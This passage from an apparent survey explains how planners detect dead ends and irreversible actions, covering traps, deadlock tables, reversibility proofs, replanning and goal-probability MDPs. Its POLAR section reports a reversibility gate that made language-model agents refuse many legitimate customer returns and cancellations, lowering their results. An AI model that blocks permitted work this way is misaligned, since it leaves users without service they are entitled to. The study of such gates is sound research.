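The best method depends on how much spare fuel the truck has. When the truck had exactly the fuel it needed, the standard planner solved 6 of the 30 delivery problems and the learning program solved 12. With 40 per cent more fuel, the standard planner solved 25 and the learning program only 11. A planner that rarely meets a dead end gains little from learning about them but still spends time on it. In several other test domains, including Airport and Freecell, learning often reduced the search substantially, but the extra computing time outweighed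 the gain.

### Traps and deadlock tables

A planner can also do most of the computation needed to detect dead ends before the search begins. *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, 2016) defines a *trap* as a condition that, once true, stays true whatever the agent does. If a trap is incompatible with the goal, every state that satisfies it is a dead end.

To find such traps, their algorithm lists all sets of up to k facts that can never be true together with the goal. It then crosses out a set if some action might lead from it to a state where none of the sets still listed is certain to hold. Crossing out one set can mean that others must be crossed out too, so the algorithm repeats this step until nothing changes. An agent in a state that contains any remaining set can only move to states that also contain one, so it can never reach the goal.

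One of their examples is the three-by-three Sokoban room from the beginning, turned so that the storage square is in the middle of the top row. With k = 1, the list contains "box on square x" for each of the other eight squares, together with "player on the storage square" and "no box on the storage square". The algorithm crosses out "box on the middle square" and "no box on the storage square", because one push up can solve the level when either is true. It then crosses out "player on the storage square", because after the player steps off, the only listed fact certain to be true is "no box on the storage square", which has already been crossed out. The seven remaining facts put the box against a wall or in a corner. The player can be on any of eight squares in each case, so these facts cover all 56 dead ends.

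Larger traps detect dead ends that involve several objects. In another example from Lipovetzky and colleagues, a narrow passage connects two parts of a warehouse, with one box at its entrance and another at its exit. The player can solve the level only from inside the passage, between the two boxes. If the player is in the main area, the state is a dead end, but neither h¹ nor h² detects it. A trap can detect it only with k = 3, because it has to combine the player's position with the positions of both boxes. The researchers tested only k = 1 and k = 2.

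Traps built from single facts can also detect dead ends that the delete relaxation misses. Suppose two counters start at 1 and must both reach 3, but raising either one to 3 resets the other to 1. The relaxation leaves out the resets, so the goal appears reachable. But the condition "at least one counter is below 3" is a trap, because the resets keep it true.

In an experiment with eight domains, Lipovetzky and colleagues ran a breadth-first search through 10,000 states of each problem and counted how many dead ends each test removed. For Sokoban, the averages were:

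| Test | Dead ends removed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| h¹, computed at every state | 2,681 | 3.9 |
| Traps of single facts | 2,472 | 0.9 |
| h², computed at every state | 2,776 | 589.6 |
| Traps of up to two facts | 2,683 | 168.5 |

On these levels, pairs of facts exposed few additional dead ends and took far longer. Pairs were worth the extra time in Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can block their own way with painted ones. Two-fact traps removed 9,549 dead ends in that domain, compared with 6,295 for single-fact traps. In peg solitaire, the algorithm found no traps of either size, although most positions a player can reach are dead ends.

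Two-fact traps take an average of 290 seconds across the domains, 287 of them for preparation. Single-fact traps take about a tenth of a second to prepare. Adding either kind to a plain breadth-first search raised the number of problems solved from 51 to 70, though the two sets of 70 were different. With two-fact traps, the search solved eight Floortile problems that it could not solve with single-fact traps. In Airport, however, two-fact traps lowered the number solved from 18 to 15 because preparation used up the hour allowed for each problem.

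Sokoban programs have long used a more specialised method, the *deadlock table*. Andreas Junghanns and Jonathan Schaeffer's solver Rolling Stone used such tables in the late 1990s. Before playing any level, a program runs a short search on each way to fill a small region with walls, boxes and empty floor, to see whether the boxes can get out. For example, four boxes in a two-by-two square can never move, so the level is lost unless all four are on storage squares. During play, the program only has to look up the area around the box it has just pushed.

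The size of the region limits what such a table can cover. Rolling Stone used regions of about five squares by four. Each square can have three contents, so a region of 20 squares has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, patterns, and one of 25 squares has about 850 billion. A program can skip many of these, such as those that contain a smaller deadlock, but it still cannot enlarge the region much. The table will therefore miss deadlocks between distant boxes, such as two boxes at opposite ends of a warehouse that can reach only the same storage square.

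### A competition in proving that no plan exists

The 2016 Unsolvability International Planning Competition tested programs that prove planning problems unsolvable, which is the same task as recognising that the starting state is a dead end. Each program had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown", and earned points only for identifying unsolvable problems. The organisers included solvable problems so that a program could not win by always answering "unsolvable", and a single false "unsolvable" disqualified it from the whole domain.

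The winner was Aidos, which Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues (2016) describe in *Fast Downward Aidos*. It ran several methods in turn. One of them, the *dead-end pattern database*, ignores most of the facts in a problem and searches the much smaller problem that remains. If it finds no plan from a partial state, it stores that state, and the main search discards every full state that matches it.

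Another method assigns a number, or *potential*, to every state. If no action can lower the potential, and the current state has a higher potential than every goal state, the goal is unreachable. For the truck with one unit of fuel, the potential can be the number of roads left to C minus the units of fuel. Driving towards C lowers both numbers by one and leaves the potential unchanged, and driving the other way raises it. The potential is 2 − 1 = 1 at the start but at most 0 once the truck is in C, so no plan exists.

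Seipp and colleagues also used a puzzle called Pebbling to tune their program. Three pebbles start on the squares (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the corner of a board, and the goal is to clear those squares. A move removes a pebble from (x, y) and puts new ones on (x + 1, y) and (x, y + 1), which must both be empty. On a large board, a search would have to examine an enormous number of positions to show that the goal is unreachable. A short proof instead gives each pebble on (x, y) the value 1/2ˣ⁺ʸ. Every move replaces one pebble with two worth half as much each, so the total stays at its starting value of 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. The squares outside the corner add up to exactly 2 on an infinite board, and therefore to less than 2 on a finite one, so they can never hold all the pebbles.

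Aidos finds such weights by solving a system of linear inequalities. The weights also serve as a proof that others can check. This is useful because a claim that a problem is unsolvable is usually harder to verify than a plan, which one can check by carrying it out in the model.

After the competition, Seipp and colleagues reran Aidos and its parts on the 455 unsolvable problems. The best version of Aidos solved 263, or 58 per cent. Potentials alone solved 234, pattern databases up to 195, and a plain breadth-first search 174. Each run first simplified the problem using pairs of facts that can never be true together. Without this step, Aidos solved 243 and the plain search 137.

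Results varied widely between domains. Potentials solved all 23 pebbling problems and all 20 based on Tetris, each time from the starting state alone, while the plain search solved 6 and 10. But on sliding-tile puzzles, every general method and the plain search each solved 10 out of 25. On cave-diving problems, Aidos solved at most 10 out of 30 and the plain search 8. A proof may take less than a second if one of the methods can exploit the problem's structure. Otherwise, the program has little choice but to search the whole graph. The programs in this competition also had half an hour for one starting state, whereas a planner that tests every state it meets may have only a fraction of a second for each.

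### Planners that learn from examples

Some newer planners learn to recognise progress from solved problems. *Revisiting Landmarks* (Hanou, Dumančić and de Weerdt, 2026) presents a planner that learns *generalised landmarks*, intermediate stages that every solution in a domain passes through. For parcel delivery, these might be reaching a parcel, picking it up, taking it to its destination and dropping it, with a loop back to the first stage while parcels remain. The planner's heuristic counts the stages left.

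The learned landmarks were tested in five domains. In four of them, the planner failed only when it ran out of time or memory. In the fifth, Spanner, the search ended without a plan in 8 of 30 problems. Spanner is also the only one of the five with dead ends. A worker walks down a one-way corridor, collecting spanners to tighten loose nuts on a gate at the end. Each spanner tightens one nut, and the worker cannot go back for a missed spanner, so walking past one can make the goal unreachable. The planner solved the other 22 problems, while a standard heuristic solved 24 of the 30.

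The cause lies partly in how the planner searches. When it completes a loop, it deletes its list of untried alternatives to concentrate on the next round, so if an earlier choice was fatal, it has no alternatives to return to. In a later test with different training problems, the planner failed in the same way on 8 of 30 parcel deliveries, even though that domain has no dead ends and the goal was still reachable from every state. It did not fail on any of them when it had learned from plans that the researchers had adjusted by hand to show a clear pattern. Hanou and colleagues suggest that a future version could also learn which states to avoid.

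Zawalski and colleagues found that planning in larger steps can make a search less dependent on its heuristic. They compared ordinary search, which evaluates the state after every action, with methods that propose a subgoal several actions ahead and evaluate only that. When they added random errors to the heuristic, the success rate of ordinary search fell sharply, in some cases to zero, while that of the best subgoal method hardly changed. They list dead ends as one of the four conditions that favour subgoals. This is likely because the subgoal generator is trained on successful solutions, so it tends to propose states from which the goal is still reachable, even when the heuristic is wrong about them.

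*GATS*, the planner that merges all paths to the same state, assigns the value 10/(d + 1) to a state d steps from the goal. A state with no known route to the goal gets 0, so the planner steers away from it. On 100 artificial tasks with dead ends and limited resources, it solved all 100 when it could try ten actions before each step, 84 per cent with five, and none with one. LATS, a search method in which a language model proposes and rates the actions, solved 92 per cent with the same limit of ten. ReAct, in which a language model chooses each action without any search, solved 64 per cent.

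But these tasks were easy for a planner. GATS had an exact description of every action, and even the hard tasks needed only about seven steps or slightly more. A simple program that used breadth-first search to measure the distance to the goal also solved all 100 tasks. The result shows that looking ahead helps an agent avoid dead ends when its model is correct and the graph is small enough to explore. The tasks did not test how well the method would recognise dead ends when the graph is too large or the model is wrong about what an action does.

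## Can an agent know beforehand whether an action can be undone?

Before taking an action, a planner can look for a way to undo it instead of testing whether a state is a dead end. If a way exists, the action cannot make the goal unreachable. This check does not depend on the goal, so a planner may need to run it only once for each action.

### Reverse plans

In STRIPS, where a state is a set of facts, an action is *reversible* in a state if some later sequence of actions, called a *reverse plan*, restores exactly that state. An action is *uniformly reversible* over a set of states if one reverse plan works in all of them. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) proposed these definitions to unify several earlier ones.

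Suppose a truck and a parcel are in town A. Loading the parcel deletes the fact "parcel at A" and adds "parcel in truck". Unloading it in A does the opposite, so this one step undoes the loading wherever the other trucks and parcels are. Now suppose the truck drives to town B and uses up the fuel stored in A. The drive deletes the fact "fuel at A", which no action can add back. Even if the truck finds fuel in B and drives back, no sequence of actions can restore the original state.

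Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, describe a quick test for whether an action can be undone. The planner keeps only the parts of the state that the action's preconditions mention, and searches the resulting, much smaller graph for a reverse plan. If there is none, the action can never be undone, because leaving out parts of the state only makes more actions possible. If there is one, and neither it nor the original action involves any other part of the state, the same reverse plan works wherever the action is possible. If other parts are involved, whether the action can be undone may depend on the state.

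For a truck that drives down a one-way road from A to B, the relevant part is the truck's position. If other roads lead from B to C and from C to A, driving back through C is a reverse plan. But if each town has only one parking space, the plan works only when the space in C is free. Chrpa and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such conditions. It starts from the facts that must be true after the action and adds actions one at a time. Whenever an added action requires a fact that is still unknown, the algorithm records that fact as a condition. For the truck, it would return the route through C and the condition that the space there is free.

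An action that overwrites something has no single plan that reverses it from every starting state. If a robot paints a wall white, the result is the same whether the wall was red or blue, and one fixed plan cannot restore both colours. The robot can still undo the painting if it has both paints and knows which colour to use. Similarly, an agent that overwrites a file can restore it only if the old contents exist elsewhere.

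Planning researchers have also written the search for reverse plans as a *logic program*, a list of rules for which a general-purpose solver finds solutions. The rules require that each action's preconditions hold and that the last state equals the first, so every solution contains a reverse plan. Finding one plan for many states also requires stating that the plan works in all of them. An extension called epistemic logic programming can express this because its rules can refer to what is true in every solution.

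In general, deciding whether an action is reversible is PSPACE-complete, and therefore as hard as planning. Any planning problem can be turned into a reversibility problem by adding two actions, one that leads from an artificial state to the start and one that leads from any goal state back to the artificial state. The first action can be undone exactly when the original problem has a plan. Morak and colleagues also proved that checking reversibility is harder than planning when both the plan and the reverse plan must be short. A reversibility check has to cover every state considered, while a planner needs a route from only one.

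Planners usually describe actions with templates, such as "load parcel p into truck t at place x". With 50 parcels, ten trucks and 20 places, this template stands for 10,000 actions. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one of these actions has a reverse plan that works in every state, then all of them do, however many objects there are. Checking the whole template for such a plan is no harder than checking a single action. But no program can correctly decide in every case whether a template is reversible in all states that meet an arbitrary logical condition, with any number of objects.

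Some actions have more than one possible outcome. Med, Chrpa and colleagues (2024), in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, call an action *weakly* reversible if the agent has a chance of undoing it whatever the outcome, and *strongly* reversible if the agent is certain to undo it eventually. In one of their examples, someone airs a room by opening the window and the door. If the window might break when they close it, the action is only weakly reversible. If the window can break only in a draught, they can close the door first, so the action is strongly reversible.

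Med and colleagues tested actions for reversibility in 20 standard domains. On average, 35 per cent of the actions in a domain had a reverse policy that works in every state, and nearly all of these were strongly reversible. Another 33 per cent had at least one outcome that nothing can undo, and the tests left 32 per cent undecided. Each test took a fraction of a second on average, so a planner can often learn quickly which actions are safe to try. But while the tests classified every action in seven domains, they classified only 3 per cent of the actions in Blocks World, where a robot stacks blocks.

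### Estimating reversibility from experience

These methods need a description of what each action does, but a learning agent may have only a record of its observations. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) proposed estimating reversibility from the order of events in that record. If a vase is always whole in earlier observations and broken in later ones, breaking it is probably irreversible.

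To measure this for two states s and s′, take all pairs of times at which the agent was in s at one and in s′ at the other. The estimate is

ψ = (pairs in which s came first) / (all pairs).

A value near 1 suggests that the step from s to s′ is irreversible, and a value near ½ means the states have no fixed order. In practice, a neural network is trained to predict which of two nearby observations came first. It can then also make predictions for states the agent has not seen before. The examples don't need to be labeled by hand, because the record already contains the order.

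Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate either to reduce the agent's reward for steps that seemed irreversible or to block those steps entirely. They tested these methods on balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a lawn without damaging the grass, and Sokoban. In the two simpler tasks, the agents learned to keep the pole up and leave the grass intact, even without a reward for doing so.

However, the estimate depends on what the agent did. If a truck starts in A and makes n trips to B, driving back between trips, the estimate is ψ = (n + 1)/(2n), which is 0.55 for ten trips. If the truck makes the trip once and stays in B, the estimate is ψ = 1, even if the road is two-way. An irreversible action can also look reversible. This happens if the observations include the truck's position but not its fuel, and each round trip uses fuel that can't be replaced.

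The network is also limited to comparing observations within a fixed number of steps of each other. Grinsztajn and colleagues show a Sokoban push that takes at least 17 moves to undo. If the limit were ten steps, the return would never appear in the training examples, so the push would look irreversible.

In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) criticise the method on similar grounds and propose counting actual returns instead. After each action, their program checks whether the agent returns to the state it left within K steps, and it keeps a running average of the results for each combination of state and action. This removes the neural network, but the estimate still depends on the agent's behaviour, because the average measures how often the agent did return rather than whether it could have. The program also can't detect return routes longer than K steps.

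They combined this estimate with a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. The combination reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent in CliffWalking, a grid with a cliff along one edge, and illegal actions by at least 99.9 per cent in Taxi, where the agent picks up and delivers passengers. But Sorstkins and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from the rollback, so the results are little evidence of how good the estimate is. The errors they counted are also recoverable. In the standard version of CliffWalking, a fall loses the agent 100 points and returns it to the start, and an illegal pick-up in Taxi loses it ten points and changes nothing else.

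A learned estimate can also help an agent recognise that it is already stuck. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a network to predict whether the agent's current state is irreversible, so that the agent can ask a human for help.

### Four classes of tool action

AI agents built on language models act through tools, such as programs that edit files, send emails or book tickets. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort these actions by what it would take to undo them if the user changed the request halfway through a task:

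| Class | What it means | Examples | Cost if the action conflicts with the new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | The action changes nothing | Reading a file, searching a database | None |
| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The cost of the inverse action, usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a later action can make the result acceptable | Sending an email, followed by a correction; booking a ticket, which can be cancelled for a fee | Always more than zero |
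| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Making a payment that has settled, deleting the only copy of some data | The agent cannot fully meet the new request |

Neither compensable nor irreversible actions allow an exact return to the earlier state, so both are irreversible in the STRIPS sense. They differ in how much the remaining change matters. An action's class can also depend on the circumstances. For example, deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup.

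Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has carried out a compensable or irreversible action, better planning cannot remove its cost. Planning can still help beforehand. A more capable model can't unsend an email, but a good planner might never have sent it. The proof follows directly from the definitions, so the difficulty in practice is classifying real tools correctly. The result applies only to actions that conflict with the user's new request. If the user changes the hotel but not the flight, a ticket that the agent has already bought adds no cost.

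They also write that if a share ρ of a task's tools belongs to the first two classes, the expected number of actions with unavoidable costs in a run of n is at least (1 − ρ)n. This does not hold in general because agents do not use all their tools equally often. If six of eight tools are idempotent or reversible, the formula gives at least three such actions in a 12-step run, but an agent that reads eleven files and sends one email takes only one.

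### Should an agent avoid irreversible actions?

If an agent takes only reversible steps, it can still reach every goal it could reach at the start. This is especially useful when the agent does not yet know exactly what the user wants, because it doesn't have to know which goals to protect. For example, a program that tidies a folder can move unwanted files to a trash directory and let the user decide whether to restore them or delete them permanently.

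But many tasks require an irreversible step. In the three-by-three Sokoban room, the push that solves the level is as irreversible as the pushes that make it unsolvable, so an agent that refuses irreversible actions can walk around the box but never solve the level. Such an agent could not make a first move in peg solitaire, because every jump removes a peg.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, tested a similar rule on six language models that handled simulated customer requests. For each tool that changes something, a person had written down what would undo it and what would be lost in the process. Before each such call, the program looked for a sequence of actions to reverse it, gave the sequence a score between 0 and 1 based on its weakest step, and refused the call if the score was below 0.8. The table shows the average task reward without and with this gate:

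| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Nemotron-9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

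The gate improved the results in eight of the 18 cases. With airline requests, it helped the four weaker models but hurt the two stronger ones. In retail, it hurt five of the six models. It mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations there, which are often what the customer wants. With GPT-OSS-120B, it blocked 150 attempts to return delivered items.

Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues counted a change as reversible only if it had an exact inverse. None of the airline tools has one, so the gate refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak model may make so many wrong changes that blocking nearly every change helps. The reward also does not measure how much harm the gate prevented.

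Avoiding irreversible actions can also fail to keep the goal reachable when time or moves are limited. In the three-disk Tower of Hanoi with a budget of seven moves, an agent that considers only the positions of the disks will classify a wrong move as reversible, even though undoing it leaves too few moves to finish. Waiting can be fatal too, as it is for a vehicle speeding towards a wall.

These problems are reasons to delay and check irreversible actions instead of banning them. Zhai and colleagues recommend arranging tasks so that such actions come late. Suppose a program books a trip in 12 steps, and the user is equally likely to change the destination after any of them. If the program buys a non-refundable ticket in step 3, 10 of the 12 possible changes come too late. If it buys the ticket in step 11, only two do.

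To check an action, a planner tests whether the goal will still be reachable afterward. A reversible step cannot make a reachable goal unreachable, so the planner can save its slower dead-end tests for steps it cannot undo. In the Sokoban room, it can skip the test for walking moves and examine only the pushes. If moves or fuel are limited, it also has to compare what remains with the distance to the goal, even after a step that looks reversible.

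How strict the rule should be depends on what happens if the agent does nothing. A 1997 planner for controlling spacecraft could take irreversible actions only to repair failures. The program that books a trip can protect against a change of plan by waiting until step 11 to book the seat, but the seat may be gone by then.

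## What changes when actions have uncertain outcomes?

When an action can have several outcomes, a plan that works if all goes well may be a poor choice, because another plan may be more likely to reach the goal. For example, whether the trip-booking program should delay buying its ticket depends on how likely the seats are to sell out in the meantime.

### The climber and the car

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, give an example called *climber*. Someone is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen down. They can climb down without it, which takes one action but has a 40 per cent chance of a fatal fall. They can also call to the people below to put the ladder back and then climb down it, which takes two actions but always works.

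Most fast planners accept only actions with a single certain outcome. To use one here, a programmer first has to remove the element of chance. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* summarises three ways of doing so that Little and Thiébaux compared:

- **Keep only the most likely outcome of each action.** Climbing down alone then always succeeds, and the planner prefers it because it is shorter.
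- **Turn every outcome into a separate action and look for the shortest plan.** The planner can now choose between "climb down safely" and "climb down and fall" as if the choice were the climber's. It picks the first, which again takes one action.
- **Use the same separate actions, but give an outcome with probability p the cost −log p.** Costs add up where probabilities multiply, so the cheapest plan is the most likely single course of events. Climbing down safely costs −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help costs −ln 1 = 0, so the planner calls for help.

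The first two methods get the climber down alive 60 per cent of the time, although a plan that always works is only one action longer. The third method makes the right choice here, but it fails on the *triangle tyre problem*, in which a car may get a flat tyre on any drive and the shortest road has no spare tyres.

Suppose that half of all drives end with a flat tyre. The short road takes two drives and passes through one town, which has no spares. The long road takes four drives and passes through three towns, each with a spare. On the short road, a flat in the town is a dead end, so the driver reaches the goal half the time. (A flat on arrival does no harm.) On the long road, the driver can change the tyre in every town and always reaches the goal. The third method still takes the short road, because it counts only one course of events on each road, and any one course has probability ½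 × ½ = ¼ on the short road and (½)⁴ = 1/16 on the long one. It leaves out the other 15 courses of events on the long road, which also end at the goal.

The mistake becomes more serious as the map grows. If the short road takes six drives and has no spares, the chance of success is (½)⁵, or about 3 per cent, while a road with a spare in every town is still completely safe.

### Planning again after a surprise

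A planner that ignores chance can still react to it by making a new plan whenever something unexpected happens. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe a program that does this with Hoffmann's planner FF:

1. Before the task begins, the program removes the element of chance, using either the first or the second of the methods above.
2. FF finds a plan from the current state to the goal.
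3. The program works out which states the plan should pass through and stores the planned action for each.
4. It carries out the first action and observes the result. As long as it finds the current state in its table, it takes the stored action.
5. If the state is not in the table, the program returns to step 2 and plans from there.

The version that keeps only the most likely outcome won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, ahead of programs that reasoned about probabilities. The version that treats every outcome as a separate action did not officially enter the 2006 competition, but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the same problems. It reached the goal in an average of 77 per cent of attempts across the nine domains, compared with 54 per cent for the official winner.

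One reason for this success is that FF is very fast. Another is that many of the problems forgave mistakes. In the competition's version of Blocks World, for example, the robot sometimes drops a block on the table, but it can pick the block up again. Problems with dead ends gave different results. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded on four problems from 2004:

| Problem | FF-Replan, most likely outcome | FF-Replan, all outcomes | Best other planner |
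|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding blocks | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Two roads, one with spare tyres | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Tower of Hanoi with risky two-disk moves | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Air travel in which each stage rarely succeeds | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In the exploding-blocks problem, a block may explode when the robot puts it down, destroying whatever is underneath. The robot should first put each block down repeatedly on one it doesn't need until the charge has gone off, but a planner that ignores the explosion has no reason to include these steps. In the air-travel problem, the most likely result of each attempt to complete a stage is that nothing happens, so the first version of FF-Replan could not find a plan. The second version found one and repeated the action until it worked.

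The second version takes an action only if there is some chance of reaching the goal afterwards. This guarantees that it never takes a step that is certain to make the goal unreachable, but it treats a 1 per cent chance of success the same as a 99 per cent chance.

Little and Thiébaux worked out when a planner of this kind loses something important. According to the blog post's summary, three conditions have to hold:

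- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where two of these paths separate, the agent's choice of action affects how likely it is to follow each one.
- There is a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially. This means that at some state on the way to the goal, one action is more likely than another to lead to the dead end, and both still leave a chance of success.

The last condition excludes two kinds of dead end. If every available action carries the same risk, a better planner can't reduce it. If an action has no chance of success, the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan will reject it anyway. The climber's situation meets all three conditions, because climbing down alone is the riskier of two actions that can both work.

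These conditions concern the chance of success, but a replanner can also take unnecessary actions where there are no dead ends. In the 2006 Blocks World problems, FF-Replan averaged 73 actions when it succeeded, while another planner that solved every problem averaged 37. The lecture slides *Planning and Optimization* (Röger and Keller, 2018) note that a replanner can get stuck in a cycle. They still recommend replanning when actions either succeed or fail, or when the probabilities are unreliable, as they may be for a robot on unfamiliar ground.

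Yoon and colleagues also tested a simple remedy called *policy rollout*. For each available action, the program simulates taking it many times, lets FF-Replan finish each run, and averages the results. On the roof, about 40 per cent of simulations that begin with climbing down alone would end in a fall, compared with none that begin with a call for help. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the exploding-blocks problems of 2006. But rollout compares options only for the current decision, because FF-Replan makes all the later ones.

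### The best chance of reaching the goal

To find the policy most likely to succeed, a planner can compute the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from each state. Let T(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The best goal probability P satisfies

P(s) = 1 if s is a goal state,

P(s) = the largest value, over the available actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) P(s′) otherwise,

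where the sum runs over all states s′. A state with no available actions that is not a goal has P(s) = 0.

On the short road, P in the middle town is 1 if the tyres are intact and 0 if one is flat, so the first drive has the value ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. The long road has the value 1. P at the start is the larger of these two values, so the planner chooses the long road.

A state is a dead end exactly when P(s) = 0. When outcomes are uncertain, an action can reduce the chance of reaching the goal without being certain to lead to a dead end. The climber has P = 1 on the roof, but choosing to climb down alone lowers the best achievable chance to 0.6, even before the outcome is known.

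If the state graph has loops, the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose that nobody is near the roof, so the climber can only climb down alone or wait, and waiting changes nothing. The equation becomes

P(roof) = max(0.6, P(roof)),

and every number from 0.6 to 1 solves it. The solution P = 1 would mean that the climber is certain to get down because waiting leads to a state from which they are certain to get down. The same circular reasoning can make a dead end look live. A Sokoban player with a box stuck in a corner can walk back and forth between two squares forever. The equation requires only that both states have the same P, and so permits any value at all.

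The correct answer is the *least* solution, which is 0.6 on the roof and 0 in the Sokoban example. A program can find it by setting P to 0 everywhere except at the goal and applying the equation repeatedly, which is called *value iteration*. After k rounds, P(s) is the best chance of reaching the goal within k actions. As k grows, these values never fall, and they approach the best chance when the number of actions is unlimited. They also never exceed any solution of the equation, because they start at or below it and each update preserves that order. If the program starts with P = 1 everywhere, it may stay at a wrong solution. On the roof, it would compute max(0.6, 1) = 1 in every round.

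Correct values do not always determine which action to take. With P(roof) = 0.6, waiting also has value 0.6, so it appears as good as climbing down, but a climber who always waits will never reach the ground. The planner must therefore choose, among the highest-valued actions, one that eventually leaves the loop.

If every action uses up part of a limited budget of fuel, money or moves, the state graph has no loops. The equation then has only one solution, and a program can compute it in a single pass backwards from the states where the task ends.

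### What is failure worth?

Maximising the chance of success ignores the cost of the actions taken. Researchers usually account for costs with a *stochastic shortest path problem*, a Markov decision process in which every action has a cost and the aim is to reach the goal at the lowest expected total cost. The standard definition requires a policy that reaches the goal with certainty from every state, so it rules out dead ends. If an agent might enter a dead end and keep incurring costs forever, its expected cost is infinite. When every policy carries this risk, they all have infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to choose between them.

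Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, extend the definition to three kinds of problem:

| Dead ends | Example | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable from the start | The car that can take a road with spare tyres | Reaches the goal with certainty at the lowest expected cost |
| Unavoidable, with a finite penalty | Travelling to a concert at the last minute | Minimises the expected cost, including the penalty for failure |
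| Unavoidable, with an infinite penalty | Climbing Mount Everest | Maximises the chance of success, then minimises the expected cost of successful attempts |

Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a concert-goer who has an expensive ticket but remembers it only on the day of the event. A private jet will almost certainly arrive in time. A normal flight is much cheaper but involves a connection, and missing it means missing the concert. They argue that a rational traveller takes the normal flight, since failure costs only the price of the ticket.

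If the penalty is a finite number D, the lowest expected cost J(s) from a state that is not a goal is

J(s) = min{ D, the smallest value over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)] },

where C(s, a) is the cost of action a. The first term lets the agent pay D and give up in any state, not only in a dead end. Without this option, a live state could be worse than a dead one. Suppose that D is 10 and that the only available action costs 1.1 and leads to a dead end nine times out of ten. The expected cost would be 1.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.1, which is more than the cost of having already failed. Giving up also guarantees that every attempt ends, so the usual methods for stochastic shortest path problems work again.

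A two-route example from Kolobov and colleagues shows how much the penalty matters. A risky route costs 1 and leads to the goal or to a dead end with equal probability. A safe route costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The expected costs are 1 + D/2 for the risky route, 3 for the safe one, and D for giving up:

| Penalty D | Give up | Risky route | Safe route | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
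| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | Give up |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | Risky route |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | Risky or safe |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | Safe route |

If the penalty is below 2, the goal is not worth pursuing. Between 2 and 4, the agent should take the risky route, and above 4 it should take the safe one. At exactly 4, the two routes have the same expected cost, although the risky route succeeds half the time and the safe route always succeeds. The planner may then return either policy, because the probability of reaching the goal affects the comparison only through expected cost.

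Kolobov and colleagues prove that once the penalty is large enough, the best policies are the same as for an infinite penalty, but they know of no general method for finding how large it must be. In the two-route example, if the risky route leads to a dead end with probability q, the safe route is better when the penalty D exceeds 2/q. This threshold is 4 when q is ½, but 2,000 when q is one in a thousand. A penalty large enough to deter an agent from likely dead ends may therefore still let it risk unlikely ones, and an agent that takes the same small risk many times will probably reach a dead end.

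Kolobov and colleagues tested a penalty of 500 on 21 problems about exploding blocks and driving. The resulting policies were also optimal for an infinite penalty, and finding them was at least ten times faster than solving the infinite version directly. The direct method must first find the best goal probabilities and then compare the costs of the policies that achieve them.

An infinite penalty also means that any increase in the chance of success, however small, justifies any finite cost. On Everest, a team that stays at base camp has zero probability of reaching the goal, the same as a team that is certain to die. A planner using this rule will therefore send the climbers up as long as there is any chance of reaching the top. If survival matters more than the summit, the planner has to include it in the goal or give death and turning back different penalties.

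### Finding the best chance in large problems

Value iteration needs the whole reachable state graph, which may not fit in memory. *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) compares value iteration with *heuristic search*, which explores only the states that seem relevant to the best policy. The search first sets P to 1 in every state except those it recognises as dead ends, where P is 0. It then follows the policy that looks best and lowers these estimates as it finds possible failures. On the roof, the program can recognise a fatal fall as a dead end and calculate that climbing down alone succeeds at most 60 per cent of the time. Once it has found that calling for help always works, it doesn't need to explore what happens after a lucky climb.

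The deterministic dead-end tests described earlier also work here. A state has a goal probability above zero exactly when some sequence of actions and possible outcomes leads from it to the goal. The program can therefore test for dead ends by assuming that the agent can choose each action's outcome. This assumption is unreliable for choosing actions, but it never causes the program to mistake a state that can still reach the goal for a dead end. When the agent has a limited budget, the program can also discard a state if even the route with the most favorable outcomes would exceed the remaining budget.

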